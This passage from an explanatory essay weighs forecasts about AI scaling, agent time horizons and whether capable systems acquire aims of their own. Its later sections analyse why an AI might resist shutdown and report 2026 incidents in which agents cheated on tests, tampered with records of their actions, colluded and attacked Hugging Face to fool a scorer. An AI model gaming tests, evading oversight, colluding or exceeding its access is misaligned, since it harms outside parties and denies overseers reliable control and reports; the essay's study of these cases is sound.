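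The curve has to flatten somewhere, because no model can predict which name a novelist will give the next character. Later researchers therefore often add a floor to the formula:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used, A is a constant, and α measures how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as computation increases. If the loss is 2 and L∞ is 1.5, even unlimited computation can cut the loss by only a quarter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats such laws as local descriptions of experiments and warns against reading them as universal theorems.

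A more serious limitation is that loss doesn't directly measure ability. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of them routine. A model can lower it by learning more football results without getting better at reasoning. A small improvement can also greatly change what a model can do. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake on 37 per cent of attempts, but at 99.9 per cent per step it does so on 90 per cent. So a developer can predict a model's loss two years in advance and still have little idea what the model will be able to do.

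### Amodei: more of the same

In his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" and have more than a decade of evidence behind them. The law he helped to find in 2020 predicts only loss. His broader claim rests on the observation that abilities improved year after year as loss fell, which is real evidence but much less precise than the formula.

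He writes that if the trend lasts another year or two, it will likely produce what he calls powerful AI. In 2024 he defined this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on a task by itself for days or weeks, and can be run by a company in millions of copies. He prefers the term to AGI, but the two are close enough in meaning to compare predicted dates.

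Amodei no longer bases his case on pre-training alone. On Patel's podcast in February 2026, he argued that reinforcement learning shows the same pattern, with scores rising steadily as developers increase the training. He also expects skills learned this way to carry over to other tasks. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of books and was not much use for anything else, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and began to do tasks nobody had trained it for. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers add more kinds of task. In the same interview, he said he was about 90 per cent confident that powerful AI would arrive within ten years, and that his hunch was one to three years.

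#### AI that speeds up AI research

Since about the summer of 2026, Amodei has also argued that AI now does enough of the work of building its successors to speed up progress. His company, Anthropic, published its evidence in *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. In a March survey of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI.

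Anthropic says that the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't the same as more progress, and that the second was probably somewhat too high as well. METR's estimate is lower still, with Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

These numbers are compatible. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, of which 8 are staff work and 4 are waiting for computers to finish training runs. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, their work takes 2 months and the whole job takes 6, so progress doubles. Even if the staff work took no time, the job would still take 4 months, so progress could be at most three times as fast unless the company also bought more computers or used them better.

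AI can help make training code more efficient. Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In that test someone else has chosen the goal and the measure of success. Choosing what to work on is harder, and Anthropic's evidence that Claude can do it is weaker. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five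 months earlier. But the researcher had chosen badly in every case, so a model could do well on this test and still be a worse researcher overall.

A larger experiment had the same limitation. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that each team closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

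Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to choose good problems, a more cautious position than chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a "year or two". The company argues that AI research mostly consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big ideas come years apart. If so, automating the routine work would speed up research a lot, even if the ideas still had to come from people. That would fall short of full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent.

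### Sutskever: the models learn badly

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever started by saying he couldn't understand how a model could pass very hard tests and still go back and forth between the same two bugs. When a user asked it to fix the first bug, it would introduce a second, and when the user pointed out the second, it would bring back the first.

Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect this second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks the models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more. He also suspects that researchers, without quite meaning to, design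 training tasks to resemble the public tests on which they want a new model to do well.

Generalization is how well a model performs in situations unlike those it was trained on. Sutskever says that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and regards this as the fundamental problem. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each turn of the wheel.

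One reply is that the teenager's eyes and sense of movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so the ten hours are only the last stage of a very long training. Amodei similarly places pre-training somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and our ancestors did neither. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could have one too. He told Patel he had ideas about what it is but couldn't discuss them, and he acknowledged that the problem might be harder if each human neuron does more computing than people assume.

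#### Data, rewards and learning on the job

Scaling pre-training also requires more text, and the internet has a limited supply. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that 100 times the computation called for only about 3.5 times the text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that this was too little, and that the text should grow about tenfold. A developer that has already used most of the good text available can't increase its text tenfold many times. Sutskever said he didn't think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he agreed it would make a difference.

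Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage because a model can generate its own attempts, but it is inefficient. In the simplest version, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it receives a single grade, and training then applies that grade to every step, good or bad. Researchers can also train a value function, which judges the model's progress along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning faster, but he thinks they would not make models generalize like people.

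He also thinks they lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning once in use. A new employee starts out knowing little about the company but is useful six months later. A standard language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and it loses what it read in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless someone has built it a system for keeping notes. Sutskever thinks the term AGI misled people by suggesting a finished mind that can already do every job. No person can do that, and neither could the system he imagines releasing, which would be like an eager 15-year-old.

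The weakest part of Sutskever's case is that the human example shows better learning is possible, but not that AI needs it. Every teenager has to spend ten hours learning to drive, but a developer can train a model once, even if that takes a thousand lifetimes of practice, and then copy it. Poor learning matters most where examples are scarce, as in a job with its own unwritten rules or an experiment that takes a year to run. Amodei thinks a model might manage many such jobs just by reading a very large amount of background before each task. Nobody has shown that this works for a job that takes a person months to learn.

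### Why Sutskever wanted a bigger computer

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and agreed to supply its newest systems. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI said it would use the deal to multiply its computing power by ten within 12 months because its research was now "worth scaling". Sutskever added, "Time to scale that SSI." This looked like a change of mind, since eight months earlier he had declared that the age of scaling was over.

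Safe Superintelligence's computing deal mostly doesn't contradict Ilya Sutskever's criticism of scaling. He objected to enlarging the old training recipe. In the same interview in which he said that proving a new idea doesn't require the largest computers, he also said that building the best possible system does benefit from much more computation. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times the computation would cut the loss by 11 per cent, and the company would probably still have less computing power than its biggest rivals. The deal makes more sense if the company thinks it has a recipe that improves more with added computation.

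It is hard for outsiders to judge whether it has one. Nvidia said it invested after seeing some of the company's secret research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This is some evidence, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest because it sells the chips. At the time, the company had released no notable model or paper. Sutskever said only that the work concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

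A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an SSI investor expected the company's first model within days. People outside the company believed that the model could update its own parameters while reading a document, which would be a form of continual learning. The report relied on that investor, unnamed experts and a post by a researcher who didn't name the company. SSI doesn't seem to have released the model afterward. If the description is accurate, Sutskever has found at least part of what he said was missing.

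### Karpathy's decade, and what happened five months later

In October 2025, Karpathy forecast that useful agents would take about a decade, in reply to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern whom a manager would want to hire. He said the systems of the time couldn't do such a person's job because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and forgot whatever anyone told them.

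He based this on two experiences. He had spent five years at Tesla working on self-driving cars, which performed convincingly in demonstrations long before they were safe to sell. He said each extra nine of reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about the same work as the one before. He had also just written nanochat, a small, complete program for training a chatbot, and found coding agents of little help. The code was unlike most of what is on the internet, and the agents kept trying to make it more ordinary, an example of the poor generalization that Sutskever complained about.

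Karpathy soon revised the part about coding. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically only started working in December. In March he left an agent to improve nanochat's training code by itself for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together shortened training by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had already tuned that code by hand and thought it was in good shape.

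Within five months, the project Karpathy had used to show what agents couldn't do became an example of an agent doing research. The research was narrow, since the agent was trying to lower a number and could test each change in minutes. Karpathy has not withdrawn his estimate that a dependable artificial employee would take ten years, or offered a new date. But he now works at Anthropic on a much larger version of the March experiment, and he probably would not have taken that job if he thought agents would be useless for the work until 2035.

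### Hassabis, Ng and Li

Hassabis says that AGI must have all the mental abilities people have. Even by that high standard, he gave it about a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of the decade when he spoke at Davos in January 2026. He says current systems don't learn continually and they plan badly over long periods. They are also inconsistent, so a model good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can make mistakes in school arithmetic. He also wants a system that can come up with an important new scientific idea as well as test one.

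He thinks filling these gaps may take one or two more breakthroughs on top of scaling, and he has said that DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas. His view of what is missing is close to Sutskever's, but his timeline is closer to Amodei's because he expects someone, quite possibly at DeepMind, to find the missing ideas soon.

Ng has long said that AGI is decades away. His reason is that building a model takes so much manual work. In his experience, engineers give a model its broad knowledge by putting great effort into choosing and preparing the data for each skill. He told NBC News in late 2025 that training recipes are so complicated and manual that they couldn't lead to AGI by themselves. On this view, progress from one skill to the next depends on people's hard work, so there is no reason for it to speed up suddenly. The argument weakens as AI takes over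 the manual work, and Anthropic's figures describe that happening.

He also accuses companies of lowering the standard for AGI so they can announce it early. In January 2026 he proposed a test to prevent this. A judge spends several days giving work to either an AI system or a skilled person, who has a computer, a web browser and video calls. For instance, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled person.

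Li doesn't give a date, and has said she doesn't really know what AGI means. She doubts that language is the right starting point. In a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, she wrote that language models are eloquent but have no experience of the physical world. When asked to estimate distances and sizes or work out how an object would look when rotated, the best models of the time rarely did better than chance. She thinks AI needs models that represent space and can predict what happens in it, which her company builds. A system without these abilities could still be very dangerous, since a cyberattack doesn't require a sense of distance. Her doubts about AGI are therefore less reassuring about risk than they might seem.

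### What happened in 2026

Mathematics is the best test of the claim that models only do well on what they were trained on, because no model can have been trained on the solution to an unsolved problem. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

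*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by a researcher who writes as djbinder, ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them to measure the overall pace of solutions. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, and a quarter of the human results over the past decade. These shares count against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes reach by extensive search.

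The first student in Sutskever's analogy would not have produced these results. Knowing every published proof by heart helps, and some of the results probably recombine known techniques in ways nobody had tried. But mathematicians knew those techniques too and had not found the results. At least within mathematics, the models now generalize well beyond their training examples.

AI has improved at mathematics faster than forecasters expected. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. When it appeared in late 2024, the best models solved under 2 per cent. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 per cent by that September, as Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Sutskever, Karpathy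 and Ng, like anyone whose forecast dates from 2025 or earlier, therefore have some reason to shorten their timelines.

Success in mathematics is limited evidence of progress toward general intelligence, because a computer can often check whether a proof is right, and reinforcement learning works best when attempts can be graded automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such easily checked tasks and its performance on open-ended ones, such as running a project or deciding what a company should sell. If they are right, the mathematical results show how far current methods go when somebody can write down the test for success, but are much weaker evidence about the rest of human work.

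Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap may be closing in at least one area. On the most open-ended programming tasks its staff set, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rate of improvement is hard to dismiss, although a copy of Claude judged the results and even these tasks are easier to check than most office work. For example, an engineer can check a fix for a crashed training job by seeing whether the job runs again.

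François Chollet, a French software engineer, has been trying to measure generalization directly since 2019. He defines intelligence as skill at learning new things, and his ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge and that should be new to the model. When the second version appeared in March 2025, the best models scored below 10 per cent, but a Google model reached about 85 per cent in February 2026. The third version, released a month later, uses small video games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Those scores predate the current generation of models. The second version stayed difficult for about a year, and the third may not stay difficult for much longer than that.

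### Were these current methods?

If the models of 2026 came from scaling up what companies were already doing in 2025, then Amodei was right, and the stall Sutskever expected will come later than he implied, if it comes at all. If they depended on a new way of learning, then Sutskever was right that the old methods weren't enough.

Sutskever and Amodei define scaling differently, so each can be right by his own definition. Sutskever told Patel he wouldn't even call the growth of reinforcement learning scaling. For him, the age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and meant enlarging pre-training, while teaching models to reason by trial and reward was a new idea that came out of research. Amodei counts both as scaling because more computation gives better results in both cases. Almost any improvement therefore shows that research matters by Sutskever's definition, and if it uses a lot of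 computing power, it is also a success for scaling by Amodei's.

A fairer test is whether the gains since November 2025, when Sutskever made his forecast, needed anything beyond the methods companies were using then. Those methods were pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and agents that use tools and write themselves notes. Anthropic describes its progress as mostly incremental and says every ability it can measure has stayed on the same curve. OpenAI has not explained how it trained the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts. Companies keep their best ideas secret, so some of the gains could have come from an undisclosed breakthrough.

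The year's public evidence fits Amodei's view better than Sutskever's. Sutskever never said when the stall would come, and he expected companies to earn enormous sums even during it, so their revenue can't prove him wrong. But a reader of his interview would not have predicted what happened in 2026. His claim about learning has held up better than his claim about scaling. He said that AI systems lacked the ability to learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a good employee does, and no released system is known to have it.

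Sutskever and Amodei could also both be right. If progress does require a new idea, AI systems that run thousands of experiments may help somebody find it, as Karpathy's agent found its 20 improvements on a very small scale. Sutskever would then be right that the methods of 2025 were not enough, and Amodei would still be right about the date, which matters more for judging the danger.

### What would settle it

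The most informative experiment would be similar to Ng's test but longer. A company would take a model trained by the methods of 2025 and start it in an unfamiliar job on the same day as several human recruits. The model could keep notes, but its parameters would stay fixed and nobody would give it an answer key. After three months, managers would compare the results without knowing whose work was whose. If the model kept up in several different jobs, the missing ability would not matter. If it did well in the first week and then fell behind the recruits, while other models continued to prove theorems, Sutskever's diagnosis would be right.

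Hassabis has suggested a test of the other ability he finds missing. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would be strong evidence of the ability, but a failure would prove little, because there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a very capable model.

Time will settle part of the disagreement anyway. Amodei's forecast of a year or two ends around the middle of 2028, and Sutskever's range begins in November 2030. If powerful AI exists by mid-2028, Sutskever was wrong about the timing, whether or not it took new ideas. Amodei was wrong if it still doesn't exist by November 2030, unless the slowdown he is now asking for is the reason.

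## Whether capable systems become agents with aims of their own

People who predict that AI systems will become agents may mean that the systems will carry out long tasks without help, or that the systems will pursue aims nobody gave them. A self-driving taxi makes thousands of decisions by itself on the way to the station, but the passenger chose the station. The taxi would have an aim of its own if it kept driving to the coast whatever address the passenger typed in.

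The word "agency" can mean acting on initiative or having aims of one's own, so the two claims are easily confused. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, defines it as the initiative to act, and points out that for years an AI in a chat window did nothing until someone asked it for something. But a system that takes initiative may still be serving someone else's aims, just as an employee who notices a leak and calls a plumber without asking is still working for the employer.

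None of the six now disputes that AI will do long tasks alone, but they disagree about whether it will develop aims of its own. Ng, who is the most dismissive of the danger, has probably done as much as anyone to popularise agents. Early in 2024 he began urging developers to build "agentic workflows", in which a model plans a job, uses tools, criticises its own draft and tries again, and his online school teaches a course on them. He presumably doesn't expect these agents to act against the people who build them.

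### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. In simplified form, the chance p of finishing a task that takes a person time t is

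$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks and on 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks.

The horizon is not the time an agent can run unattended, though people often read it that way. An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, and one that runs for a week may have achieved nothing.

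GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours late that year and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and she gave it about a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours.

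In November METR published results from a new set of longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

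The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

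Agents do far worse on the work companies actually give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) collected figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He puts the horizon at 80 per cent reliability at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google; by his account, estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

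METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best model came close, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short. So the gap between easily checked and open-ended work also limits how long agents can usefully work alone.

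The horizon of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on whether cheating counted as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught it cheating on the test tasks more often than any other public model it had examined with the same standard setup. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The longer figure is well outside the range that METR's test could measure reliably, but much of the model's apparent capability still came from breaking the rules.

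### Why almost any goal might be a reason to resist

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable enough AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means, or instruments. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it has no fear of death.

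The content of an AI's goal might have little effect on whether it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an AI can end up in one of four situations, one of which is being switched off, and its goal is to reach one of them, picked at random. In three cases out of four, it has to stay on to reach it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves more generally that in environments with a certain structure, the best plan for most possible goals keeps more options open.

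Whether resisting is worthwhile in a particular case depends on three numbers. Let s be the chance that the AI finishes its task if nobody interferes, q the chance that somebody switches it off before it finishes, and c the amount by which resisting would lower its chance of success, for instance because people might notice and take the job away. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability s(1 − q). If it resists, and resisting works, it succeeds with probability s − c. An AI that cares only about finishing therefore resists when

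$$c < s\,q$$

On a five-minute job, the chance that anyone switches the AI off halfway might be one in 100,000. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding when left on, resisting would make sense only if it lowered that chance by less than 0.0009 percentage points, and almost any kind of resistance would lower it by more. On a year-long project, the chance of being switched off might be 30 per cent, and resisting would make sense if it lowered the chance of success by less than 27 percentage points. The two claims about agents are therefore connected, because longer tasks give a system more reason to protect the goal it already has, even though they don't give it new final goals.

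The argument can fail in several places. Developers don't choose goals at random, and Turner later warned against treating his theorem as evidence about what trained models will do. A model may also have goals besides finishing its task. If training has made it treat disobedience as a failure in itself, c is enormous and the model leaves the switch alone. Most employees likewise stop writing a report when the boss cancels it, even if they were keen to finish. The formula also assumes a system that weighs outcomes and picks the best, whereas a trained model might be closer to a large collection of habits, some of which have nothing to do with getting the best outcome. Extra resources are also of little use for a limited job such as booking one train ticket, where a second data centre wouldn't help.

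#### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei accepts some of these objections. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he rejects the idea that training inevitably produces a system that seeks power. He thinks this idea assumes that AI is single-mindedly devoted to one narrow goal, while his company's researchers have found something much messier. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and further training selects among them.

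But Amodei doesn't find this very reassuring, because a complicated mind can go wrong in more ways than a simple one. Models are trained on a lot of science fiction in which machines rebel, and one might come to behave like those machines. It might start from a reasonable moral premise and conclude, for example, that people deserve to die for the way they treat animals. Or it might develop a personality that likes power for its own sake. He doesn't call any of these likely, but he thinks models are unpredictable enough that some will develop dangerous aims unless developers take care. He also thinks a rare failure could matter a great deal when millions of copies are running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

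Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for more than twenty years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a system with a hundred goals can use power to achieve all of them. That is true unless some of those goals rule out using power this way, as honesty and respect for people's decisions would. So Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree about whether a system keeps such goals as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky expects them to wear away because they interfere with all the system's other goals, while Amodei thinks careful training can make them last.

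### What the others expect

Sutskever made his best-known remark on the subject in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where he said that a system becomes more unpredictable the more it reasons. Early deep learning mostly copied judgments that people make in a fraction of a second, so people could usually predict its answers. A system that reasons for a long time can reach conclusions that nobody expected, and he pointed out that the best chess programs are unpredictable even to the best human players. He also said that the systems of the time were agents only to a very slight degree and that future ones would be agents in a real sense.

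In Sutskever's chess example, a grandmaster can't predict the program's next move, but anyone can predict that it will try to win, because its programmers fixed that aim. Unpredictable reasoning makes a system harder to supervise step by step, since its supervisor may not understand why it did something. But the example doesn't show that the system's aims will also drift. That conclusion needs a separate claim, which Sutskever probably also believes, that training, unlike the rules of chess, doesn't fix the aim exactly.

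Ng treats an agent as software whose builder decides what it is allowed to access. In late 2023 he tested whether GPT-4 would pursue a goal by catastrophic means. He told it to reduce carbon emissions, pointed out that people cause most of them, and gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war. However he worded the request, the model wouldn't use the command and proposed things like a publicity campaign instead. This is decent evidence that a goal alone doesn't make a language model ruthless in pursuing it. But GPT-4 couldn't work unaided for long, and nuclear war is about the easiest bad idea to recognise. Cases where a small breach of the rules would help a lot are harder.

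Karpathy wants people to decide how much freedom to give an agent and to adjust it as they learn what they can trust the agent to do. In a talk in San Francisco in June 2025, he called this an autonomy slider. A programmer might let AI complete a line of code, then rewrite a file, then change a whole project, and would move the slider back when the AI made a mistake. He recommended building something closer to Iron Man's suit, which a person wears, than to a robot that flies off alone, because a model can write a thousand lines in seconds but someone still has to check them. By March 2026 he was giving agents much more freedom himself, leaving one to work alone for two days.

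Hassabis takes the possibility of unwanted aims seriously. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he suggested testing agents in hardened simulations, with security strong enough to keep the AI in and hackers out. A year later he said developers should test for deception above all, because a system that can deceive its testers makes every other test unreliable.

Li has said much less about agents. She has long held that machines have no values apart from those of the people who make and use them, and in a 2024 article she and the philosopher John Etchemendy argued that language models can't feel hunger or pain because they have no bodies. They may well be right, but a system can pursue an aim without feeling anything, as a chess program does.

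Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, would avoid the problem by limiting autonomy. In November 2025 he proposed "humanist superintelligence", which would far exceed people in fields such as medicine but stay within fixed limits and have little freedom to act alone. A system that only reads scans and suggests diagnoses has little opportunity to take control of anything. But customers will pay more for a system that finishes the job than for one that keeps asking permission, so a company that insists on permission may lose them. Security specialists interviewed in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) said businesses remained as keen on agents after the summer's incidents as before.

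### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined in over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

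Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. They mostly didn't submit these answers, because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. On 11 July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find clues. OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

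#### Persistence, or something else

One reading is that the agents were over-persistent and kept trying to pass a test long after a sensible person would have reported that it was broken. Khetan Gajjar of the security firm Mimecast told Tredger that agents without firm limits "will simply keep going until they hit a technical or commercial wall". Much of METR's evidence fits this reading. The cheating usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible, and the attack was mainly a search for information about the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small ways. Wherever they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people. They discussed all this openly in their written reasoning, which they made no effort to disguise.

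Some agents ran experiments to help the others even though doing so would probably ruin their own chance of passing, which persistence doesn't explain. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Nobody had asked the agents to help their peers, but METR concluded that they joined partly because they expected the research to be useful to everyone and partly because they were generally inclined to help each other.

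This is a motive beyond the assigned task, though it falls well short of a plan to take over the world. It may be less selfless than it looks. Many of the agents believed they had already spoiled their own results by seeing the forbidden answer, and recruiters told them they had nothing to lose as a result. If the agents believed this, they didn't think they were sacrificing anything, and a slight tendency to cooperate would be enough to explain what they did.

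OpenAI could separate these readings by rerunning the test and truthfully telling some agents that they had already passed and that nothing they did could change their score, then letting them find the message board. If they ignored it, the original agents were trying to pass, but if they joined an attack, they had an aim that passing the test doesn't explain. A second group, whose scores still counted, would show how much of their own chance of passing they were willing to give up for others.

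METR couldn't run that experiment, because it had no access to the main model involved. It also agreed to leave out whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. On 28 July, the day before it accepted those terms, it had asked AI companies to let outside investigators run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then it had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

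Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who think AI will change society gradually, consider the attack mainly a security failure. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they point out that known safeguards would have stopped it and that the agents were incompetent at hiding what they did. They take some comfort that this behaviour became public while agents were still far from able to do serious harm. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

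Cotra was one of the investigators, and the same facts alarmed her. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents' clumsiness is reassuring only if they don't get better at concealment as their other abilities improve. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed some tampering, since skillful tampering would be the hardest to find.

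Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" in descriptions of such events, because using it treats software as a person and hides more important issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but the question of aims remains, because the experiment above would answer it whether or not anyone thinks the agents had intentions in the human sense.

### The other cases of 2026

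By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Its agents reached outside sites including those of American federal agencies and an Australian government health statistics portal, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils safety product after rogue AI incidents* (2026). Persistence is the simplest explanation for most of this. An agent that needs data for a task and finds access blocked tries to get in anyway. If it had an aim of its own, its targets should have something in common that its tasks don't. Investigators could check by comparing what agents on unrelated tasks looked for.

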